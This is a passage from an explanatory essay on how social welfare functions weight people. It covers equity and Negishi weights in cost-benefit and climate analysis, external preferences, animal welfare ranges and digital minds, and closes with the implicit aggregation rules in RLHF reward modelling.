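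*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) social welfare function is not society's own*, a critique of the weights, warns that applying them to property losses could be very inefficient. For example, a flood wall might prevent $400,000 of damage to homes whose owners have twice the median income. With η = 1.3, this benefit counts as about $162,000. If taxpayers on the median income pay $300,000 for the wall, it fails the cost-benefit test, even though the owners would have been willing to pay for it themselves. If the owners do pay, their costs get the same low weight as their benefits, and the wall passes. The objection is therefore strongest when officials could charge the people who benefit.

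According to the same critique, people could end up with unequal protection against death. Richer people will pay more to reduce a small risk of dying. Suppose someone with twice the median income would pay 1.5 times as much as someone on the median, and someone with half the median would pay two thirds as much. Without weights, protecting the richer person counts about 2.3 times as much as protecting the poorer one, while with η = 1.3, protecting the poorer person counts about 2.7 times as much. Officials can avoid both results by giving every life the same value and leaving that value unweighted. The UK Treasury's reasoning about health supports this approach. The Treasury discounts extra years of life at only 1.5% because it holds that their value to people does not fall as incomes rise.

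### Whose dollar measures climate damage?

The weights matter more for climate change, because incomes differ much more between countries than within Britain. The social cost of carbon is the total damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose a tonne causes $10 of damage in a rich region with an average income of $60,000, and $30 of damage in a poor region with the same population and an average income of $6,000. The unweighted cost is $40.

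Some climate models get this result by using Negishi weights. The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of utilities, where each person's weight is one divided by the utility she gets from an extra dollar. If η is 1, the rich region's utility has ten times the weight of the poor region's, which exactly cancels the greater value of a dollar to the poor. Modellers use these weights because otherwise maximising total utility would mean moving money from rich regions to poor ones until their incomes were equal. With them, the existing distribution of income counts as optimal, and modellers can look for efficient cuts in emissions.

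Equity weights instead apply the income formula to the damage.

| Method | Rich region's weight | Poor region's weight | Cost of one tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | 1 | 1 | $40 |
| Equity weights, η = 1, in the rich region's dollars | 1 | 10 | $310 |
| Equity weights, η = 1.3, in the rich region's dollars | 1 | 20 | about $610 |
| Equity weights, η = 1, in the poor region's dollars | 0.1 | 1 | $31 |

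The $310 and $31 figures reflect the same ethical view, because losing $310 lowers the utility of someone in the rich region as much as losing $31 lowers the utility of someone in the poor one. A government that used $310 as the carbon tax in the poor region would charge people there ten times too much. Anyone who quotes an equity-weighted cost of carbon should therefore say whose dollars it is in.

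Defenders of Negishi weights can object that equity weights turn climate policy into a wasteful form of aid. Equity weights would justify spending $300 in the rich region to prevent $30 of damage in the poor one, even though people there would much rather have $100 in cash. But their preference for cash is no reason to let the damage happen if nobody is going to send the cash. The objection also treats the rich region as a donor, when it may be causing the damage.

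Negishi weights are also hard to combine with ordinary discounting. A modeller who discounts benefits to future people because they will be richer accepts that a dollar is worth less to the rich. Negishi weights cancel this effect when she compares regions today, so she needs a reason to treat the two cases differently.

### Reading weights backwards from taxes

Economists can use the inverse-optimum method to infer which welfare weights would make the existing tax system the best one available. Suppose that giving a poor household $1 costs the government $1.20, because some recipients work less and pay less tax. Suppose also that taking $1 from a rich household raises only $0.60, because rich people respond by earning or declaring less. The government must then take $2 from the rich household to give $1 to the poor one. If it considers the present system the best available, it must be indifferent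 to this change, which means it gives a dollar to the poor household twice the weight of a dollar to the rich one.

Unlike the equal-sacrifice method, this method accounts for how people respond to taxes, but the answer depends on estimating those responses correctly. If taking $1 from the rich household in fact raises $0.80, the government needs to take only $1.50, and the implied weight is 1.5.

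The method also assumes that the government chose its taxes on principle. If rich people pay low taxes because they fund election campaigns, the calculation will give them a high weight, and nobody could use that weight to criticise the taxes. The method is more useful for checking whether a government's policies are consistent. If the government can give a poor household $1 by taking $2 from a rich one, it should not build a road that costs the rich household $3 for every $1 it gives the poor one. This holds even if the government thinks the poor household's dollar deserves a weight of 4, because taxes could provide the same dollar at a lower cost to the rich household.

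### Desert and other reasons

People consider more than income when they decide who should get more. Suppose Ann and Ben each have £30,000 after tax. Ann earned £40,000 by working long hours and paid £10,000 in tax, while Ben lives on an untaxed inheritance. The income formula gives them equal weights, but many people would rather give a tax cut to Ann.

In 2016 the economists Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed generalised marginal welfare weights, which can depend on reasons like these. Each person's weight is the value placed on giving her one more pound in her present situation, and a small reform is an improvement if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. If Ann's weight is 1.5 and Ben's is 0.5, moving £100 from him to her adds 150 and subtracts 50. A utilitarian who thought they had the same utility function would see no gain in the transfer.

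Saez and Stantcheva wrote, in a passage Manski quotes, that the weights capture "society's concerns for fairness" and need not be tied to anyone's utility. Manski objects that this seems to assume an outside authority, perhaps a moral philosopher, who sets the weights. The method also includes no test of whether the reasons for a weight are good. The arithmetic is the same whether an official lowers Ben's weight because he did not work for his money or because she dislikes his religion.

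### Asking people

One answer to Manski's question is to take the weights from people's own views about distribution. He shows why their everyday choices may not reveal these views. One person's purchases have almost no effect on a country's income distribution, so even someone who cares deeply about equality may buy and save as a selfish person would. If she could set the country's policy, though, she might accept a loss to herself for more equality. This is another reason to doubt estimates of η from insurance and saving.

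Researchers can instead ask people directly. A common question uses an image from the economist Arthur Okun, who compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. The respondent considers a rich person with twice a poor person's income and says how much of a small transfer could leak away before she would rather not make it. Freeman and Groom calculate that the largest acceptable leak is 50% if η is 1, 58% if η is 1.25, 65% if η is 1.5 and 75% if η is 2. Someone who answered 60% would have an η of about 1.3. Her answer may reflect priority for the poor as well as the falling value of extra money as income rises, since the question doesn't separate them.

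Freeman and Groom also asked government officials, academics and others which η the Treasury should use for discounting. The median answer was 1 overall and 1.4 among the experts. Such a survey measures informed opinion about a technical parameter, and its respondents may not share the general public's views about fairness.

Estimates of η also depend on whether the poor person lives at home or abroad. Estimates from domestic taxes are usually between 1 and 2, while those from foreign aid can be below 1. If η is 0.7, someone with a tenth of the reference income has a weight of about 5, compared with about 18 if η is 1.25. Governments seem to give poverty abroad less weight than poverty at home, and a formula based only on income can account for this only by changing η.

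## Who should be counted, and which of their preferences?

All the methods so far start with a list of people and a full set of preferences for each person. Changing the list or the preferences changes the weights, even if everyone on the list formally counts equally. For example, a government that leaves foreigners out of its cost–benefit analysis gives them a weight of zero, whatever formula it applies to everyone else.

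Preferences about other people are the simplest case. Suppose that, on a common scale of utility, plan P gives Ann 10 points and Ben 0, Q gives them 6 each, and R gives Ann 0 and Ben 8. Q has the highest total, 12. If we also count Cleo, who has nothing at stake herself but adores Ann and gains 0.6 points for every point Ann gains, the totals become 16 for P, 15.6 for Q and 8 for R, so P wins. Although all three people have a weight of 1, Ann's interests now count 1.6 times as much as Ben's.

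Dislike works the same way. If Cleo is indifferent to Ann but loses 0.7 points for every point Ben gains, the totals are 10, 7.8 and 2.4. P wins again, because each point Ben gains adds only 0.3 to the total.

### Should malice and devotion count?

Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued in 1977 that our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. The person's other preferences would still count. Ben's interests would then count fully again, but Ann would still benefit from Cleo's devotion.

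The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, also writing in 1977, would have excluded the devotion too. He distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire swimmers. Dworkin thought counting their wishes would count the swimmers' interests twice. Or suppose healthy racists want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient even though a black patient needs it more. If their wishes count, the black patient's chance of treatment depends on how much other people respect him.

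H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that the swimmer's preference and the admirer's are each counted only once, and that ignoring the admirer's would mean failing to count him. Hart is right if the purpose of the sum is to satisfy preferences. If its purpose is to measure how well people's lives go, Cleo's wish for Ann to do well should count only to the extent that Ann's success improves Cleo's own life.

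This distinction is hard to apply. A father whose daughter needs an operation would grieve if she died, and his grief is part of his own life. But Cleo's distress when Ben does well is also part of her own life, so an official who counts the father's grief needs a reason to ignore her distress. Harsanyi's test has a similar problem with resentment. A worker who resents his employer for withholding his wages has a complaint about justice, but an unsympathetic official might call it envy.

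Excluding preferences can also lead to a choice that everyone affected opposes. Suppose Ann and Ben hate each other so much that each loses 1.5 points of utility for every point of personal benefit the other gets. If both get 10 points of personal benefit, each has a utility of 10 − 15 = −5, so both would prefer that neither get anything, which gives each a utility of 0. An official who ignores the hatred will give them the 10 points anyway, violating the Pareto condition as it applies to their actual preferences. Harsanyi could accept this, but he would have to restrict his theorem's unanimity assumption to preferences that pass his test.

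### Does caring about others cost you influence?

Counting benevolent preferences can penalise the people who have them. Suppose five siblings have interests of their own, measured on a common scale, and also care about each other's total utility. Primus counts each of the others' utilities at 0.2, and the other four count everyone else's at 0.1. If T is the sum of all five utilities, and p and s are Primus's and another sibling's own interests, then

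U(Primus) = p + 0.2 × (T − U(Primus))

U(sibling) = s + 0.1 × (T − U(sibling)).

Solving each equation for U gives (p + 0.2T)/1.2 for Primus and (s + 0.1T)/1.1 for each of the others. Adding up all five and solving for T gives

T ≈ 1.77 × p + 1.94 × (the sum of the other four's own interests).

Primus's own interests therefore get about 92% of the weight of each sibling's. If Primus cared about nobody else, they would get 110%.

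It barely helps to let each sibling care only about the others' own interests, and not about whom the others care about. Primus's interests then have a weight of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, and each other sibling's have a weight of 1 + 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.5, so Primus still gets only 93% of the weight that each of the others gets. Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences would make the five weights equal.

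Some people think Primus's lower weight is correct. If a treat worth one point goes to Secundus, Primus's utility still rises by about 0.32, because Primus is pleased for Secundus and for the others who are pleased too. If Primus gets the treat instead, Secundus gains only about 0.16. Primus loses less than Secundus by missing out, so a group that wants to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible should give Primus's own interests slightly less weight.

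This is a good answer if the siblings' affections are fixed and known. It is less convincing if the sum represents an agreement that each sibling chooses to join, because a sibling could then gain influence at the others' expense by caring less about them, or pretending to.

These equations can also have more than one solution. If Ann and Ben each care only about the other's utility, the equations are satisfied whenever their utilities are equal, whatever the number. A unique solution exists if the shares each person gives to others add up to less than 1, as Primus's four shares of 0.2 do.

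### The member who is against everything

On their original scales, Ann and Ben both prefer Q, worth (6, 3), to a coin toss between P and R, worth (5, 2). Suppose Dora joins the group, and her utility is minus the sum of theirs. She values Q at −9 and the toss at −7, so she prefers the toss. Whenever Ann and Ben agree that something is better, their sum rises and Dora disagrees. The Pareto condition therefore never requires the group to rank one option above another.

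Harsanyi's theorem still holds, but it no longer rules much out. With a weight for each member, the group's score is

(w(Ann) − w(Dora)) × u(Ann) + (w(Ben) − w(Dora)) × u(Ben).

If all three weights are 1, every plan scores 0. If Dora's weight is 2 and the others stay at 1, the group acts on her preferences alone and picks R. All the weights are still positive, as the theorem requires, but the group can choose plans that make both Ann and Ben worse off.

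A group could give Dora no weight, and people bargaining over whether to form a group would have no reason to invite her. But disagreement alone can't justify excluding her, because Ben disagrees with Ann about every pair of the three plans and nobody would exclude him for that. Ben cares about what the plans do for him, while Dora wants only for the others to do badly. To exclude her and not him, the group needs a rule about the content of preferences, such as Harsanyi's or Dworkin's.

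In a very large group, the condition may rule out almost every option, even without someone like Dora. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) considers limiting a powerful AI to actions that make nobody worse off. He argues that in a population of billions, any choice the AI made, including doing nothing, would make somebody worse off.

### Who would gain control of an AI that adds up utilities?

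Cederborg also objects to an AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities after variance normalisation, which divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation. He imagines that the AI could hand control to any of a vast number of successor systems. One man, say Hugo, wants one exact design and finds all other outcomes equally worthless. Ordinary people would be happy with many designs and unhappy with many others. Cederborg concludes that Hugo's preference would outweigh those of billions of ordinary people.

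The arithmetic supports him. Suppose there are N options, weighted equally in the average. Hugo's standard deviation is about 1/√N, so after normalisation he gains about √N from getting his way. Someone who likes half of the options and dislikes the other half has a standard deviation of 1/2, so they gain 2. Hugo can therefore outvote about √N/2 such people.

| Number of options | Opponents Hugo can outvote |
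|---|---|
| 100 | 5 |
| 1 million | 500 |
| 260 billion billion | 8 billion |

The last number is large, but 68 independent yes-or-no decisions about a design already produce more combinations than that.

The result depends on how finely the AI divides up the options. If its designers sorted the outcomes into 1,000 broad kinds and gave each an equal share, Hugo could outvote only about 16 people. It also depends on what his opponents want. If each of them found Hugo's outcome terrible and all the others equally acceptable, their utilities would be as concentrated as his, and two of them could stop him. Cederborg replies that for most people a great many outcomes are almost as bad as the worst one, so they can't concentrate their opposition like this. Range normalisation avoids the problem because Hugo's gain is 1, the same as everyone else's largest possible gain.

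Hugo has this influence because his wishes are narrow, and he would have just as much whether he wanted everyone hurt or a particular garden planted. A cruel person who would enjoy any of a wide range of cruel outcomes gets no such advantage.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) criticises another proposal, which gives people power for being malicious. The proposal is a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the earlier proposal for an AI that acts on people's better-informed wishes. A delegate bargains for each person, and all the delegates must negotiate as if a randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome. We saw earlier that this kind of baseline can reward cruel preferences, and in a large group the effect can be extreme.

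Suppose 999 people agree on an outcome worth 100 to each of them, and one fanatic wants to inflict a punishment worth −1,000,000 to each. A random draw is then worth

0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ −900

to each of the 999, so their delegates would rather accept a lesser punishment worth −500 for certain. If the fanatic's preferred punishment were worth only −10,000, the draw would be worth about 90 and they would concede very little. The more harm someone wants to do, the more his delegate can demand.

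Removing the random draw creates another problem. Cederborg points out that if the AI follows majorities, a united 51% could have it hurt the other 49% for their own mild enjoyment. A weighted sum would normally prevent this, because the minority would lose far more than the majority gained.

Cederborg suggests that the AI should ignore a preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of the AI considering it. This goes further than Harsanyi's rule by giving people some control over which preferences about them count. It would remove the fanatic's threat if he hates the others. But a fanatic may believe that punishing them will save their souls, and someone would have to decide whether that is concern for their well-being. Many ordinary preferences, such as a wish for higher taxes, are also partly about other people, and requiring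 approval from everyone affected would exclude most political preferences.

### How much welfare can a chicken have?

Animals can't fill in surveys or bargain. Range normalisation would treat the gap between a shrimp's best and worst lives as equal to the gap for a person. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has tried to estimate how large these gaps are. It defines an animal's welfare range as the difference between the best and worst welfare the animal can have at a given time. It sets the human range at 1 and takes the best human state to be the average welfare of an average person in full health.

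The researchers assumed that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. A welfare range is therefore a rate for converting welfare between species, with no ethical priority added. They searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for over 100 traits that might indicate how intense an animal's experiences can be, such as signs of complex decision-making or emotion. They combined several ways of scoring the traits, and adjusted the results for the probability that each species feels anything and for how fast its experience might run.

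| Species | Median estimate | Interval from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The median estimate for chickens, 0.332, compares the intensity of experiences at a moment, so it doesn't mean that one person is worth three chickens. Comparing whole lives also requires knowing how long they last. The value of a change in farming depends on how far it moves an animal within its welfare range. Rethink Priorities gives an example in which a chicken's range is 10% of a human's, and both ranges extend equally far above and below neutral. Moving from a conventional cage to a cage-free barn takes the chicken from 50% to 25% of the way down the negative half of its range. Each year of this improvement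 is worth 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 of a year of healthy human life. With the median estimate in place of 10%, it would be worth about 0.083.

If a chicken's life could go much further below neutral than above it, the same move would be worth more. For example, suppose the human range is −50 to 50 and the chicken's is −9 to 1 instead of −5 to 5. The move then averts 2.25 points of suffering instead of 1.25, which raises its value from 0.025 to 0.045.

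Rethink Priorities calls its estimates placeholders, which fits their wide intervals. Its researchers find it implausible that bees have a larger range than salmon, but they kept the result because they had no principled way to correct it. They also think dropping the assumption that only experiences matter would lower the animals' numbers by at most about two thirds. The estimates are most useful for decisions that would be the same across most of each interval.

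### Which species should set the unit?

Averaging over rival hypotheses about animals causes another problem, which Brian Tomasik describes in Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. Suppose we can help either one human or two elephants, and we think two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, all animals count equally. Under the second, they count in proportion to brain size, which makes an elephant worth a quarter of a human in this example.

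| Unit | Animals count equally | Brain size counts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human = 1 | Two elephants = 2 | Two elephants = 0.5 | Two elephants = 1.25 |
| Two elephants = 1 | Human = 0.5 | Human = 2 | Human = 1.25 |

We should help the elephants if we use a human as the unit, but the human if we use the elephants as the unit. The ratios are the same in both rows, but whichever value we fix, the other varies between the hypotheses. In general, the elephants have the higher average unless a human is worth more than twice as much under the brain-size hypothesis as under the other one.

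Shiller (2024), in *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights*, defends using human welfare as the unit in Rethink Priorities' estimates. He argues that we know how much a pricked finger hurts by feeling it, and learning how brain size relates to suffering wouldn't make it hurt more or less. The hypotheses therefore disagree only about what animals feel, so we should adjust the animals' numbers. St. Jules, in *Welfare and moral weights*, also recommends the human unit, because the kinds of welfare we value directly are based on human ones. He adds that using this unit raises the priority of animals.

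A critic in the discussion of Shiller's essay is suspicious of treating one's own welfare as fixed, because an alien who did the same would conclude that humans are worth more than aliens on average, while humans would conclude the opposite. A defender can reply that each has direct evidence about its own experience that the other lacks, so they may reasonably disagree. The critic then imagines a person who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain. She has no experience to hold fixed, so she faces Tomasik's problem again until her memories return.

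The human unit also works only if human lives are valuable for the same reasons under every hypothesis. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* describes a case with two equally likely moral theories, one of which implies that helping animals does 500 times as much good as improving human health. Improving human health still has the higher expected value, because much more is at stake for humans under the other theory. Someone who treated human benefits as equally valuable under both theories would get the opposite answer. She can't determine by introspection whether to treat them that way, because the theories differ in how much an experience matters, not in how it feels.

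### Minds that can make copies of themselves

Engineers might one day choose the welfare ranges of AI systems, whereas evolution set those of animals. Nobody knows whether any AI system has welfare. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe digital "super-beneficiaries", which, like Nozick's utility monster, would get far more welfare from the same resources than humans do. A digital mind might be cheap to run, feel more intense pleasure than any human, or think so quickly that it experienced 1,000 years in one calendar year.

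Maximizing the plain sum of welfare could then require humans to give up almost everything. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a compromise might reduce total welfare very little. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans kept 0.01%, total welfare would be about 99.99% of its maximum. If the future is rich enough, humans could still live very well on their share. The compromise helps less while resources are scarce, since 0.01% of today's world economy would not feed everyone.

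Range normalisation would give each super-beneficiary the same influence as a human, but it wouldn't limit how many there are. Suppose Ben is a piece of software. On the original scales, P beats Q by 10 to 9. If Ben makes one copy of himself with the same preferences, and each Ben gets a weight of 1, Q wins by 12 to 10. With seven Bens, R beats Q by 28 to 27. Having n Bens has the same effect as setting k to n. A program could gain votes this way in minutes, while a human family would take decades to gain them by having children. If every mind had one vote, whoever could pay for the most copies would win the election.

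One remedy is to divide a single weight among all the copies. This protects Ann, but a million copies in pain then count no more than one. The remedy also becomes harder to defend as the copies lead separate lives and develop different aims. Nobody thinks identical twins should get half a vote each just because they started with nearly the same genes.

How many votes people get and how much their welfare counts are separate questions, so they can follow different rules. A society could give full weight to the suffering of each copy of a person while giving the person and all their copies a single vote between them, or it could require anyone who makes a copy to get permission first and provide for it. Even without votes, seven copies whose welfare counts fully would have seven times the claim on resources that one has. A weighted sum of welfare over a fixed group can't settle whether creating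 the copies was good, because the options differ in who exists.

It may also be unclear how many minds there are. A company can run one set of model weights on thousands of machines, each handling many conversations at once. An official who wanted to give each mind equal weight could count the model, the machines or the conversations, and the totals could differ by a factor of millions. Bostrom argued in 2006 that running the same conscious program on two computers would produce twice as much experience as running it on one. Someone who thinks identical runs add nothing would count a thousand of them as one mind. Shiller would not simply extend Rethink Priorities' method to machines. Language models require particular caution because they learn from human writing, so they can produce the outward signs of feeling whether or not they feel anything.

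## Whose preferences count for how much when a model is trained on human feedback?

Companies that train language models rarely write down welfare weights, but their training methods imply some. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Annotators read a prompt and two answers to it, and say which answer is better.
2. Engineers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible.
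3. The engineers train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

In step 2 they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer x to answer y is

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is an answer's score, or reward. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 4, to 98%.

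Each answer gets only one reward, as if all annotators had the same preferences and sometimes made mistakes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if annotators really disagree, fitting the rewards resolves their disagreement by the Borda count, a voting rule.

### Why the reward follows the Borda count

An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn rivals, as judged by randomly drawn annotators. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A-B-C, the other 40% rank them B-C-A, and every pair is compared equally often.

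| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** | **0.31** |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

If engineers have unlimited data and can give each answer any reward, an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

1. The best-fitting rewards are those that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.
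2. If an answer wins more often than its reward predicts, raising the reward improves the fit. If it wins less often, lowering the reward does. So at the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share, which is its Borda score.
3. Let f(t) be the predicted share of wins for an answer with reward t. Since σ is an increasing function, f(t) rises with t.
4. Every answer y therefore has a Borda score of f(r(y)), so the rewards and the Borda scores put the answers in the same order.

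The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found the equation in step 2 by 1929, while working out how to score tournaments.

The fitted reward model matches each answer's average win rate, but not each comparison. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time. The true figures are 40% and 100%, which also average 70%. The model therefore ranks B above A, although 60% of annotators prefer A.

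The Borda count favours people who like answers that few others object to. Here the 40% get their first choice and the majority get their second. This is a good compromise if the 40% hate A, but a bad one if they hardly mind A and the majority love it. Critics also object that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

The result also depends on which answers are in the pool. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. If the pool contained B, C and four paraphrases of A, and annotators had no preference between the paraphrases, each paraphrase would win 54% of its comparisons and B would win 52%. A language model usually writes the answers in the pool, so the phrasings it tends to produce can determine which annotators' preferences prevail. In 2025 Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang showed that engineers can reduce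 this effect by giving less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but someone must then decide how to measure similarity.

Even the way engineers clean the data can change which answer ranks first. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. The fitted reward then ranks answers by how many majority votes they win, and A comes first because it wins both of its votes.

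Step 3 can magnify a small lead. In the idealised case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(s × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The value of s is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. If the original model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives B about 1.4 times as often as A when s = 1, and about 21 times as often when s = 10.

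Real reward models can't set each answer's reward independently, because they score all answers with the same parameters. This can make them break even the Pareto condition. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model that adds up fixed features of an answer can rank x above y although every annotator prefers y. The parameters that best fit most of the other comparisons may get this one wrong. No set of positive weights on the annotators' utilities could produce such a ranking.

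### How strength of preference gets lost

Suppose 32.4% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 4 units of utility, and 67.6% prefer B by 1 unit. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, A's expected win rate is

0.324 × σ(4) + 0.676 × σ(−1) ≈ 0.318 + 0.182 = 50%.

A's average utility is higher by 0.324 × 4 − 0.676 × 1 ≈ 0.62, but its win rate in the labels is 50%, as if the answers were equally good. More labels would not help, because a population in which nobody cared either way would produce the same win rate.

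The utility is lost because the S-shaped curve flattens as stakes grow. A stake of 1 unit moves a person's chance of choosing her favourite from 50% to 73%, and a stake of 4 units moves it to 98%. A's supporters therefore have four times as much at stake but only about twice the influence on the win rate, so each unit of their utility gets about half the weight. If everyone always chose their favourite, a stake of 4 would have no more influence than a stake of 1, and the comparison would be a majority vote.

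Using these units also means comparing utilities between people. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person's stake depends on how consistently she chooses. If Ann and Ben care equally about an answer, they can still end up with different stakes. Ann labels carefully and picks the answer 98% of the time, so her stake is about 4. Ben hurries and picks it 73% of the time, so his is about 1. As with just-noticeable differences, the stake measures how well a person discriminates between options rather than how much she gains.

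### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large this loss can get. They assume that each person's utility for every answer lies between 0 and 1, and that she prefers x to y with probability σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function and β measures how closely choices follow utility. With β = 5, someone whose utilities for two answers differ by 1 picks her favourite 99.3% of the time, while someone whose utilities differ by 0.04 picks hers 55% of the time.

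A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method achieves. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

To see why, suppose 9.2% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others, while the remaining 90.8% get 0 from the special answer and 0.04 from each of the others. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so each answer wins half of its comparisons with any other. No method can identify the special answer from these data. If there are many answers, a method will almost certainly choose a different one, with an average utility of about 0.036 instead of 0.092.

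In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same distortion as RLHF, even though it trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay near the original |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β for large β, and at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit |
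| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

An example with three answers shows why RLHF can do so badly when the model must stay near the original. Let β be 5. For 97% of people, X is worth 0.2, Y is worth 0 and Z is worth 1. For the other 3%, Y is worth 1, and X and Z are worth 0. X beats Z 3.2% of the time, while Y beats Z 3.6% of the time because the minority nearly always picks Y. If nearly all the comparisons involve Z, Y gets a higher reward than X. This does no harm if the model can learn to answer Z. But if the original model almost never gives Z and the penalty keeps Z rare, training moves the model from X to Y, even though X's average utility (0.194) is more than six times Y's (0.03).

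Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other permitted model, rather than one that maximizes a single reward. The name refers to Nash's equilibrium for games, not to his bargaining rule. In the earlier example of a voting cycle among P, Q and R, Nash learning would give each option a third of the time.

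The proof of the bound compares Nash learning's model with the one that has the highest average utility. With β = 5, the chance that a person prefers x to y exceeds one half by at most 1.25 × u(x) − 0.493 × u(y). Nash learning's model is preferred to the best one at least half the time, so 1.25 times its average utility is at least 0.493 times the best average utility. The best average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.5, times that of Nash learning's model.

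This guarantee limits the worst case, but it doesn't specially protect a minority with strong preferences. In the example with 32.4% and 67.6%, if slightly fewer people had the strong preference for A, Nash learning would always give B. RLHF may also do better in practice than its worst case suggests. A 2026 follow-up co-authored by Haghtalab is subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

The bounds also depend on assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. This is less strict than range normalisation, since a person's best answer need not reach 1, but it is still an interpersonal comparison, because it assumes that nobody has more than one unit at stake. If the minority in the first example gained 10 from the special answer instead of 1, the labels would hardly change, since the minority already picked that answer 99.3% of the time, but the ratio would rise to about 25.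 The ratio also depends on the zero point. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities would change no choices but would reduce the original ratio from 2.5 to about 1.05.

### Asking people for more

One remedy is to collect two comparisons from each person and record that they came from the same person. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between two kinds of answer, while another population is split into two equal camps with strong, opposite preferences. With one comparison per person, each kind of answer wins 50% of the time in both populations. With two comparisons of similar pairs, people in the camps nearly always choose the same kind of answer twice, while indifferent people do so half the time. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences, and that asking people to pick the best of three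 answers can do something similar.

Engineers could then maximise any welfare function, so they would have to choose one, and their choice could affect how answers rank. For example, an answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but the first has a higher Nash product. With two comparisons, the unit of utility would still depend on how consistently people choose, so careful annotators would still seem to care more.

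Ratings and response times are more direct evidence of how strong a preference is. Someone who rates two answers 9 and 2 probably cares more about the difference than someone who rates them 6 and 5, and people often decide faster when they have a clear favourite. But adding up raw ratings gives more weight to people who use the ends of the scale, and treating speed as strength gives more weight to fast readers. Engineers can compare each person's time with her own average, which removes the extra weight on fast readers but also hides whether she cares more than others about everything.

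### Protecting the group that does worst

Maximin training fits a separate reward function for each group of annotators and trains the model to raise the lowest group's average reward. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a version called MaxMin-RLHF in 2024, arguing that ordinary RLHF can ignore minorities. Maximin gives a group of ten people the same protection as a group of ten thousand, so how engineers draw the groups affects each person's weight.

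Maximin also requires comparing the groups' levels of welfare, but choices between answers reveal only differences in welfare. Suppose one group prefers A to B by 4 units, another prefers B to A by 1 unit, and the model may randomise. The annotators make the same choices wherever each group's zero is set, but the zero changes how often maximin gives A. If each group's welfare is set to zero at its worst answer, maximin gives A 20% of the time. This rises to 50% if zero is set at a coin toss between the answers, and to 80% if it is set at each group's best answer.

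Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set the zero point of utility at the coin toss. They propose maximising a weighted sum of utilities while keeping everyone above a chosen floor, and treat maximin as the case where the floor is as high as possible. They prove that setting a floor is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. With the two groups above and a floor of zero, the model has to toss a coin, which requires giving each unit of the second group's utility four times the weight of the first group's. Nash's bargaining rule likewise leads to a coin toss between a headache and a life. If the model answers many different questions, though, a group can lose on one and make up for it on others.

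### Rescaling stakeholders' utilities

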